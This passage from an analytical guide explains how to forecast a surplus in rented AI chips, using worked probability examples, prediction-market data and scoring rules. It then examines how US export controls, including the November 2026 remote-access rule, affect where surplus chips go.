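Small differences in wording can also change the probability a lot. In the spring of 2026, the prediction market Polymarket listed two questions about Ornn's H100 index, according to Struct, a site that tracks such markets. One would resolve yes if the index fell to $3 on any day before the end of May, and the other if the index was between $2.00 and $2.30 on 30 June.

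If a price moves randomly with no trend, it is about twice as likely to touch a distant threshold at some point as to be beyond it on the final day, because a price that touches the threshold is equally likely to finish on either side. A forecaster who gives a 15 per cent chance that such a price will be below $1.90 on 31 December should therefore give about 30 per cent to it falling below $1.90 on at least one day up to then. Using a monthly average, as in the H200 question above, keeps a one-day dip or a single odd reading from deciding the result.

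The rules also need to cover missing data. The June question had rules for a value that fell exactly between two brackets or was not final within seven days. A question that runs for a year should also have a substitute index, in case the original changes its method or is discontinued.

### A worked forecast

This example forecast uses invented inputs. Installed capacity on 5 December 2026 is set to 1, and customers use all of it. The median estimates for 5 December 2027 are 1.9 for supply and 2.0 for demand, where demand means the amount buyers would take at the full-cost price. The forecast counts a surplus if demand is below 85 per cent of supply on that date, a threshold that allows for some capacity being idle during repairs or between customers.

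1. Divide median demand by median supply: 2.0 ÷ 1.9 = 1.053.
2. Take natural logarithms of this ratio and of the threshold: ln 1.053 = 0.051 and ln 0.85 = −0.163.
3. Subtract the first from the second to find how far the ratio has to fall: −0.163 − 0.051 = −0.214.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the log ratio, here 0.3: −0.214 ÷ 0.3 = −0.71.
5. Look up the share of a normal distribution that lies below −0.71, which is 24 per cent.

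Logarithms suit this calculation because errors in growth multiply. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.78 and 1.42, which is within a factor of 1.35 of its median. That range is wide, but SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2028 chip spending by 28 per cent in eleven days, a change of 0.33 on the same logarithmic scale.

The next table changes one input at a time.

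| Change | Chance of surplus |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Median supply 1.6 | 10% |
| Median supply 2.2 | 41% |
| Median demand 1.6 | 51% |
| Median demand 2.4 | 9% |
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 14% |
| Standard deviation 0.4 | 30% |
| Threshold 80% of supply | 18% |
| Threshold 90% of supply | 30% |

Modest disagreements about growth matter most. Two careful people could put median demand at 1.6 and 2.4. The first would then think a surplus more likely than not, while the second would give it less than a one in ten chance.

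Two of the inputs are especially doubtful in December 2026. The earlier projections of chip sales would multiply the total ever sold by 2.0 to 2.4 during 2027, so a supply median of 1.9 is plausible only if a lack of power, or the retirement of old chips, keeps some of them out of use. The illustration also starts with supply and demand in balance, but real rents were far above full cost, so buyers would have wanted more chips than existed at the full-cost price. If this unmet demand was a fifth of capacity and demand grew at the same rate, the median for 2027 would be 2.4 and the chance of surplus 9 per cent. Nobody can observe unmet demand directly, and customers who order from several suppliers at once make it look larger than it is.

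### When supply and demand move together

The calculation needs the uncertainty of the ratio, which depends on whether supply and demand tend to move together. If the standard deviations of their logarithms are s for supply and d for demand, and their correlation is r:

- variance of the log ratio = d² + s² − 2rds

With d at 0.3 and s at 0.2, a correlation of one-third gives the standard deviation of 0.3 used above. With no correlation, the standard deviation rises to 0.36 and the chance of surplus to 28 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, they fall to 0.18 and 12 per cent.

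Supply and demand are likely to be positively correlated because suppliers build less when demand weakens. NOWnews reports that Anthropic and Google can both cancel their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and a supplier that loses such a customer can postpone its next building. Finance also links supply to demand. Waters reports that Nvidia reduced its conditional commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in its November results. If weak demand makes lenders less willing to fund the neoclouds, some of their planned capacity will never open.

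Lead times limit this adjustment. A developer can easily delay a data centre planned for 2029, but will probably finish one due in three months, whose chips may already be in production. The correlation should therefore be weaker in a one-year forecast than in a three-year one.

For the rental market alone, the correlation can be negative. When a tenant gives back a cluster, demand falls and the number of machines for rent rises. The US restrictions on Chinese customers could work the same way, and Parekh points out that they arrived just as a lot of other compute was coming up for rent. A correlation of −0.3 would raise the chance of surplus to 30 per cent.

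A normal distribution also underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes, because many buyers depend on the same investors and the same few AI developers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a funding crisis in which median demand is only 1.4 and suppliers cut median supply only to 1.8. Including this scenario raises the chance of demand falling below 85 per cent of supply from 24 to 28 per cent, and the chance of a severe surplus, with demand below 60 per cent of supply, from 3.0 to 4.7 per cent. The second increase is proportionally larger, so the crisis matters much more to a lender worried about a collapse than to someone forecasting a mild surplus.

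### Add the base rate and market signals

A forecaster can combine the model with the base rate by converting both to odds. A probability of 24 per cent is odds of 0.24 ÷ 0.76, or 0.316. A base rate of 10 per cent a year, within the rough range from earlier booms, is odds of 0.111. With a weight of two-thirds on the model:

- combined odds = 0.316^(2/3) × 0.111^(1/3) = 0.223, or 18 per cent

The base rate gets less weight here because it comes from guesses about forgotten booms. It also describes serious surpluses, which are rarer than a shortfall of 15 per cent.

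The forecaster then adjusts the odds for market signals. If a fall in multi-year rents like the one reported in November is twice as likely in the year before a surplus as in other years, it doubles the odds to 0.446 and raises the probability to 31 per cent. The factor of two is invented, and a short history with several false alarms does not support a much larger factor.

A forecaster who had already reduced median demand because rents were falling would count that fall twice by also doubling the odds. The same news can also be counted more than once. NOWnews and several other outlets repeated The Information's article on unsold servers without adding independent observations. A forecaster who doubled the odds for each of three such articles would reach 64 per cent. One safeguard is to set the model's inputs using data up to a fixed date, such as the end of October, and use only later news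 to adjust the odds.

The last step is to use the 31 per cent chance of a surplus to answer the question about H200 rents. Suppose the index would average below $1.90 in only 60 per cent of surpluses, because long contracts would keep some chips off the market, and in 5 per cent of other cases, because the H200 is ageing. The answer is then 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.05, or about 22 per cent. The forecast would read: "On 5 December 2026, a 22 per cent chance that Ornn's H200 index averages below $1.90 in December 2027." The inputs here are invented, but anyone could check a forecast like this made with real ones.

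### What happened after earlier warnings

Few of the well-known warnings were this specific. In September 2023 the venture investor David Cahn wrote in *AI’s $200B Question* that companies were overbuilding GPU capacity and that the shortage would give way to a "supply glut". He doubled Nvidia's GPU sales of about $50 billion a year to cover the energy to run the chips, then doubled the result to give the chips' users a 50 per cent margin. Each year's investment therefore had to produce $200 billion of revenue over its lifetime, and even generous guesses about AI revenue left a gap of $125 billion.

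Cahn repeated the calculation in June 2024 in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, which put the gap at $500 billion and reported that start-ups could by then get GPUs fairly easily. He expected another shortage later that year, when Nvidia's next chip arrived, and then a reset once buyers had stockpiled enough chips. He didn't say when the reset would come.

His warning seemed right for more than a year. One-year H100 rents fell by 29 per cent in 2024 and reached about $1.70 in October 2025, slightly below the illustrative full-cost price of $1.80. A question about whether H100 rents would fall below full cost by the end of 2025 might have resolved yes. But GPUs ran short in 2026, and SemiAnalysis described a run on them after Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. H100 rents were far higher a year after their low, so a deadline one year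 later would have changed the answer.

The revenue gap was a poor guide to when a surplus would occur. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised the required revenue to $1.5 trillion in July, 7.5 times the 2023 figure, and there had still been no general surplus outside China. Cahn's method compares the lifetime revenue that one year's chips need with a single year of AI revenue. This is fair when investment is steady, because several years' worth of chips are earning revenue at once, but it is too strict early in a boom. For example, a $600 billion revenue requirement spread over five years is $120 billion a year. Investors and technology companies with profits from other businesses can also keep buying chips for years before AI revenue covers the cost.

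In December 2025, Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data centres would fall behind schedule in 2026 while people adopted AI faster. Amazon's unpowered servers and Anthropic's growth fit this forecast, but SemiAnalysis disputed how common the delays were. The forecast would have been easier to score if Cahn had named the share of capacity that would open late.

Another scare began on 21 February 2025, when the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two data-centre operators, according to Gizmodo. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) adds that Microsoft was moving some planned international spending to the United States. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* reports that Microsoft leased about 20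 gigawatts in total, so the cancellations affected less than 2 per cent of that capacity.

A month later TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had walked away from a further 2 gigawatts of pending leases over six months. The analysts thought the main reason was Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training, according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. They saw an oversupply only relative to Microsoft's own demand forecast at the time, though many readers took the finding to apply to the whole market. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that Google took over capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta did the same in the United States.

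Fidelity also mentions growing scepticism about AI spending after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build AI much more cheaply than its Western rivals. If models needed fewer chips, the planned data centres might be too large. This argument had no date either. H100 rents fell by roughly 15 per cent over the first ten months of 2025, more slowly than in 2024, and then rose. Rents don't show how many chips DeepSeek's methods saved, but by 2026 other demand had more than made up for any saving.

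### Prediction markets on GPU rents

Traders have been able to bet on GPU rents since 2026. Kalshi, a prediction market regulated in the United States, sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 per cent. On 6 August, a bet that H200 rents would average more than $5 that month cost 30 cents, according to Roberts (2026) in *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*. In May, traders gave a 40 per cent chance that the B200 would rent for at least $5.91 on the coming Friday, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

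Kalshi also combines contracts into forward curves, which show the rents traders expect on later dates. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein read a forward price of $5.41 for the B200 from the curve Kalshi launched in July, compared with a record high of $7.39, according to *Kripto türevleri yapay zeka hesaplama gücü piyasasına erken girdi*. The analysts compare compute to electricity, because nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. A forward price for compute therefore reflects expected scarcity and includes no storage costs. In August the data company Dune found that no market was pricing in a collapse.

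The markets' early forecasts were poor. Roberts reports that Kalshi's curves suggested rents would stay fairly constant, but the B200's rent then rose by about 62 per cent between late August and early November. Even two days before a contract closed, the market's expected rent was typically about 10 per cent off. Few people were trading. By 27 July, Kalshi's GPU markets had handled contracts worth $4.4 million and Polymarket's only $285,000. Polymarket's question about a fall to $3 had attracted 20 traders and $829.

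Agreement between the two markets is weak confirmation because both settle on Ornn's index (Denk and Shehdula, 2026, *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*). Futures on another index would help. CME Group (2026) planned to launch H100 and B200 futures on 5 October, based on rental prices collected by the data company Silicon Data. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission then extended its review by at least 60 days, so trading will start in early 2027 at the earliest, 聯合新聞網 reports.

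CNA's *Kalshi in talks to raise funds at $65 billion valuation* reports that the regulator was concerned about price manipulation. Forecasters should be concerned too, because if an index depends on few trades, someone with a large bet could push it across a threshold for a day. Moving a monthly average would cost much more.

### Score the forecast

The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

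- Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A score of zero is perfect, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. The illustrative 22 per cent forecast would score 0.05 if H200 rents stay above the threshold and 0.61 if they fall below it. The rule rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes the probability is 22 per cent gets the best expected score, 0.17, by reporting that figure, while rounding down to zero would worsen the expected score to 0.22.

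Suppose a general surplus finally arrives in 2027 after three years without one. These hypothetical forecasters each gave a probability for every year:

| Forecaster | 2024–2026, each year | 2027 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Always 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 10%, then 40% for 2027 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who raised the probability of a surplus, but never above 40 per cent, has the best score, while the permanent pessimist has the worst despite being right about 2027.

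Four questions are too few to separate skill from luck. Questions about five chips on the same index add less information than five independent questions would, since the chips' rents tend to move together. A better test would ask about rents, Nvidia's inventory, data-centre openings and developers' revenue, with deadlines every quarter. Forecasters should also record their supply and demand estimates, because errors in the two can cancel out and produce a good score.

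### Common errors

- **Treating announcements as capacity.** In the worked example, overstating the year's additions by half would raise supply from 1.9 to 2.35, and the chance of surplus from 24 to 50 per cent.
- **Extrapolating one growth rate.** If Anthropic had kept growing as it did in the first quarter of 2026, its annualised revenue would have passed $500 billion by the end of the year. In the third quarter it was about $67 billion.
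- **Ignoring chip generations.** An H100 rent that starts at $3 and falls by 26 per cent a year, as it did between early 2024 and October 2025, drops below $1.80 within two years. Newer chips could still be scarce. A question with a distant deadline should therefore cover a newer chip as well.
- **Leaving the date open.** If the risk of a surplus is 10 per cent every year, the chance of at least one is 19 per cent over two years and 65 per cent over ten. Someone who predicts a glut without a date will probably be right eventually, but a lender deciding on a two-year loan needs the 19 per cent.

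## Work out what export rules do to surplus chips

Because of export rules, not every spare chip in a worldwide forecast of surplus is available to every buyer. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and, since November 2026, has also restricted rentals of them by Chinese companies in other countries. A forecaster has to estimate how much capacity those companies would have bought or rented and where it will go instead.

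### How a restriction changes prices

Closing a market makes chips scarcer and dearer inside it. The chips that would have gone there add to supply elsewhere, so prices in the open market fall. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 chips rent for $4 an hour, 80,000 of them to customers in open countries and 20,000 to customers in a country that the rules then close. Only 5,000 chips still reach the closed country, and the owners offer the other 15,000 elsewhere. With a constant elasticity of demand, in each market:

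- new price ÷ old price = (chips before ÷ chips after) raised to the power of (1 ÷ elasticity)

If the elasticity is 1, the rent falls to $3.37 in the open countries and rises to $16 in the closed one. If the elasticity is 2, the rents are $3.67 and $8. The open market is larger, so its rent changes much less.

The open-market price may hardly fall in a shortage, because customers on waiting lists take the extra chips, but in a surplus owners have to cut rents further to find users. Manufacturers should respond by making fewer chips, so the discount in open countries will probably fade within a year or two. Prices in the closed market stay high for as long as the restriction works.

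Chinese prices only partly fit this. In September 2026, dealers were asking 3.4 million yuan for an H100 machine. If it held the usual eight chips, that is about $64,000 per chip, well above the $40,000 assumed earlier for an installed chip. But H200s rented for only about $3.45 an hour in China that month, while Ornn's index for the same chip was $6.53 in late November. The dates differ, and the Chinese quotes were for single servers, which can't run large training jobs. Chinese companies could also still rent chips abroad, which would have held down rents at home.

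### The H20: stock made for one market

When export rules close a market, owners can redirect chips that also sell elsewhere, but chips designed for that market may have few other buyers. Nvidia's H20, which the United States restricted in April 2025, is the best-measured example.

In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia took the $4.5 billion charge, sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the restriction and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million, or 4 per cent, of the charge. There was some demand outside China, but far too little to absorb the stranded chips. The US government agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, yet Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October.

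For a chip made for one market, a forecaster can estimate:

- expected write-down = value of the stock and orders × chance of a new restriction × share of the value that other buyers won't pay

If a company holds $5 billion of stock and there is a 30 per cent chance of a restriction that would wipe out 90 per cent of its value, the expected write-down is $1.35 billion. The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held for China at the end of 2025 carried much less risk, because customers everywhere use the H200 and its rental price rose steeply in 2026.

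### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the advanced-chip controls that the bureau had first issued on 7 October 2022. Nvidia had responded to the first version with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. The 2023 revision covered those too, and Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Each revision could therefore strand products that companies had designed to comply with the previous one.

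In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export chips almost anywhere. US partners and the industry protested. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US then loosened its policy on direct sales to China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved Chinese customers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) recounts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial. They now review them case by case if the chip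 has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits include the H200, which has a TPP of about 16,000, but exclude the B300, at 40,000 or more.

Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese buyers legally. Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licences by the end of April 2026. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 still includes no data-centre sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. A forecaster who expected surplus H200s to be sold to China under the licences would have been wrong for most of the year.

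### Exports only after domestic buyers

The January rule ties exports directly to surplus. To have an application judged on its merits, the exporter must certify that:

- US supply is sufficient, and the exports will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips;
- making the chips will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of its shipments to US users.

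If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US users, it could ship up to 300,000 to China and Macau. To ship its entire reported stock of 700,000 there, it would need to have shipped 1.4 million to US users.

These conditions are hardest to meet in a shortage, when any export might delay an American order. They become easier to meet once US customers have moved on to newer chips, although the cap then stops growing because it depends on US shipments. The foundry condition also favours old stock over new production, because making a new H200 uses wafer capacity that TSMC could devote to newer chips.

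Congress considered a similar test in the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill in October 2025. The Act would have made sellers offer advanced chips to US customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern, but Congress dropped it from the final bill that December.

Order books are a weak basis for such tests. Lee and colleagues showed that buyers order more than they need when they fear a shortage. A backlog of cancellable orders could therefore block exports while a surplus is already forming. An order also counts as domestic demand even if the chips will sit in a warehouse without power, as Amazon's did. If buyers cancel together, the backlog disappears and the exporter can apply to send a large batch of ageing chips abroad. Domestic-priority rules are thus likely to delay exports and then bunch them near the end of a boom.

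### China's own limits and the US tariff

China restricts purchases too. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Such orders can block a sale that Washington has licensed, so for legal sales:

- exports to China = the smallest of (what the US licenses, what China admits, what customers will buy at the final price)

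A US tariff raises that final price. The looser licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and officials still refuse by default to license shipments from other countries. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) reports that a presidential proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 per cent duty on certain advanced chips. If a Chinese customer will pay at most $30,000 for a chip, the duty leaves the seller with no more than $24,000, 20 per cent less.

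The duty applies to imports that do not help build up the US technology supply chain. It therefore makes exports to China less attractive but does little to discourage sales to American data centres.

The January rule also treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it would use the chips. Officials judge an H200 sale to a site in China case by case, but they presume refusal if the company wants to put the chips in, say, Malaysia. Surplus H200s could therefore, in principle, go more easily to a data centre in Beijing than to a Chinese-owned one abroad.

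### The rule of November 2026

Renting was the main legal alternative. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A new BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre in any foreign country if the exporter knows that the site gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The countries are China, Macau and others under a US arms embargo. A company also falls under the rule if its ultimate parent is based in one of them. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is:

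- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

With overheads, 750 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, and at $3 an hour each they rent for about $20 million a year. A B300 has 2.5 times the TPP of an H100 on 8-bit figures, so 300 B300s would match their total. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that total TPP without a licence, as a small order.

Data centres in different buildings count together towards the limit if they share resources and work as one system. Three linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies provide 1,200 in total, which is over the threshold, but if the sites are truly separate, each is under it. A Chinese company could still rent many small blocks from separate sites, which would be useful for serving customers but poor for training a large model.

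The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Indirect use counts too, for example when a customer from another country trains a model for a Chinese company. Exporters must obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter is presumed to know of the forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information.

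Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS has not defined "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably covers anything above the 12,000,000 threshold. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

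A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences, provided that the supplier reports the transactions every month. The exception does not extend to remote access. In practice:

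| Transaction | Licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports 100 B300s for local customers | Yes |
| A US cloud company sends B300s to its own site in Malaysia for American customers | No, if the supplier reports it |
| That site rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| A French company's site in France rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| The French site rents Chinese companies 500 H100s in total, with no linked sites | No |
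| A data centre in the United States rents chips to a Chinese company | No |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, which lists leasing inside the United States among the remaining loopholes. Systems that only recommend products, services or content, such as those of online shops, are also exempt. The exemption excludes anything that generates text, images or software, and the exporter has to report the arrangement.

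According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS will judge applications for the five countries case by case, considering US security, each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The United Arab Emirates has its own licensing arrangement, and A&O Shearman says officials presume approval under it.

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, removing its country tiers and its controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. BIS kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with US technology, which is why it can regulate a chip made in Taiwan and used in Malaysia.

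BIS's power to regulate what the owner does with the chip afterwards is less clear. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported such a bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. In the rule, BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal, for example where a Chinese company was the remote user of more than half of a site's compute. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. A forecast for 2027 should therefore allow for a court or the government narrowing the rule.

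### What had happened by early December

The evidence so far is mostly paused shipments, loans and contracts. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. They did not know whether the halt was temporary, but an industry insider cited in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) said it was. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Nvidia's distributors were refusing to sell to companies that rented any computing power to Chinese businesses. Both steps go further than the rule, so the effects in the first weeks may be larger than the lasting ones.

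The Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal a day after the rule took effect, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. A person familiar with the matter said Damac provides infrastructure that Alibaba uses for Nvidia computing. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, to supply TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

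AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the broadest total, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis says companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. If that money was spread over five-year contracts at the prices Nebius has cited, it would pay for 100 to 125 megawatts. The total includes delayed business, some of which may return once BIS explains how to apply for a licence.

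No source has yet measured a fall in Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Existing tenants have until February, so a fall might not appear before then. Zhipu AI did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned, and Reuters reported that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. But the rule took effect late that month, and developers miss release dates for many other reasons.

### How much capacity could lose its tenants?

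The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access provides about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Its figures in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) put the total at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, and about 75 per cent of the remote access in South-East Asia. This implies that China would rent the equivalent of about 0.4 million H100s abroad, including 0.3 million in South-East Asia. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including overheads, the South-East Asian share would draw about 0.4 gigawatts.

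The total of 1.7 million looks low. The institute estimates that 24 per cent of it is rented abroad and another 22 per cent is smuggled chips, which would leave only 0.9 million H100e for everything else. Yet Epoch AI credits Huawei with 0.53 million H100e in 2025 alone, and Huawei and Cambricon together might add 0.6 to 1.1 million in 2026. If China's true total were 2.4 million and the amount rented abroad were still 0.4 million, remote access would provide 17 per cent of the total rather than 24.

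Other figures for the region's exposure measure different things. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of 23.5 gigawatts. It also cites industry and government sources who estimate that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, the country's main data-centre state. But much of what ByteDance rents may be outside the rule. A source familiar with the operator DayOne said TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of DayOne's 2.3 gigawatts of bookings and used its share for ordinary processors. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but that includes some sales in Taiwan and China.

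Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data-centre operators' Chinese customers and was only starting to collect them, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A landlord that rents space to a cloud company may not know who uses the chips inside.

Future construction is even harder to predict. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators had contracted for more electricity than they needed to lock in its price, and had reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Some of those projects might have failed anyway. Johor's investment official expected some delays but no widespread cancellations. One banker thought the effect would take three to six months to become clear.

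### Where the displaced chips go

American companies are the most likely replacement tenants, because they are short of powered buildings at home and the Malaysian sites already have power. They can also rent the chips there without shipping any hardware. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Wall Street Journal that only US firms could match the lost Chinese demand. Some operators had prepared by writing contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US rules changed. Aolani signed an American AI company in September and wants at least 70 per cent of its customers to be American by mid-2027.

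New chips are easier to redirect than installed ones. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, expects North American cloud companies to buy much of what Nvidia can't sell to China, because they are still short of compute. But where power is the limit, vacated sites in South-East Asia may be worth more to American companies than the chips Nvidia redirects to the United States.

Losing a tenant can hurt an operator even if it finds another quickly. Suppose an operator rents H200s to a Chinese company for $5 an hour. The tenant leaves, the chips sit idle for three months, and an American company then rents them for $4 an hour. In the year after the first tenant leaves, the operator's income is 40 per cent lower. If its loan payments took 65 per cent of the original income, it could not meet them.

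The lender would then find fewer buyers for the chips. Selling them to another Malaysian company counts as a transfer within the country and needs a US licence, but selling them to an American company's local subsidiary doesn't need one. Moving them out of Malaysia has also become harder since July 2026, when the country introduced its own controls on exports of advanced US chips. Forced sales in the region would therefore tend to go to American-owned companies, at lower prices than an open auction would bring. Some industry officials expect small operators to smuggle their chips into China instead.

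A local surplus in Malaysia would barely change the global balance. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China will add 1.3 million H100e in 2027, about half of it through remote access. Even if Chinese companies lost all of that remote access and the 0.4 million H100e they already rent, the total would be just over 1 million H100e, or about 1 per cent of the 107 million that the supply trend implies will have been sold worldwide by the end of 2027. In the earlier worked forecast, lowering median demand by 1 per cent raises the chance of a global surplus by about one percentage point.

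### Will Chinese companies have less compute?

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress thinks the new rules could roughly halve either remote access or China's total growth in compute; it is unclear from the summary in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* which he means. If remote growth halves in 2027, China adds about 1 million H100e instead of 1.3 million. If total growth halves, it adds 0.65 million. Based on the institute's starting figure, China would have 2.35 to 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2027, compared with 3 million without the new rules.

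These totals may understate the loss for training. Chinese developers rely on Nvidia chips for the early stages of training, and the threshold excludes large rented clusters. SemiAnalysis expects the developers to train more at home and use overseas chips to serve customers. That would increase demand for the chips they already have in China, since small overseas blocks can't replace a large training cluster.

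Chinese companies might also obtain licences, use the recommender exemption or rent in the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance run online shops and social media and also build advanced models, so officials will have to decide which of these a data centre is used for. Operators in South-East Asia expect licences to be hard to get, but the number BIS approves by February will be better evidence.

### Do the controls achieve their purpose?

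The United States wants to limit China's ability to develop AI that threatens US security, and supporters of the controls expect them to widen the gap in compute between the two countries. Researchers in both countries estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by about six months. ABC News reported that several Chinese laboratories were lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the Wall Street Journal that the November rule would be "a pretty big shift" if the government enforced it even half-heartedly.

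Critics can reply that six months is a small lead after four years of controls. Supporters would answer that the gap would have widened without rented and smuggled chips, which the institute estimates provide nearly half of China's compute. The November rule offers a partial test of that answer. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented compute in 2027 but their models stay as close to American ones, either compute matters less than supporters think or the companies have replaced what they lost from other sources. If the gap grows, the controls probably contributed, although American developers are also adding compute very quickly.

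The most immediate cost of export rules is lost sales. These hurt Nvidia little while American customers are waiting for chips, as its $130 billion forecast suggests. They would hurt much more in a surplus, because a chip Nvidia couldn't sell to a Chinese customer might have no other buyer willing to cover its cost. Nvidia would then have more reason to press for looser rules, and the government would have a weaker argument that exports take chips from Americans.

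Jensen Huang argues that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology. Without Nvidia's chips to buy, they will spend more of their money at Huawei, which spends over $27 billion a year on research and development. Huawei has said its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. An industry insider told Yicai Global that China will build new computing centres with domestic servers next year even if progress is slower and returns are lower.

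This may not produce many more Chinese chips in 2027, because Huawei is short of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity. The November rule also tightened checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The critics' case is stronger over five or ten years, since guaranteed customers give Chinese suppliers a reason to invest in the memory and manufacturing capacity they lack. Supporters can point out that Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips, so allowing Nvidia's sales would not have preserved its market share for long.

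The rule also burdens friendly countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the easier "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules.

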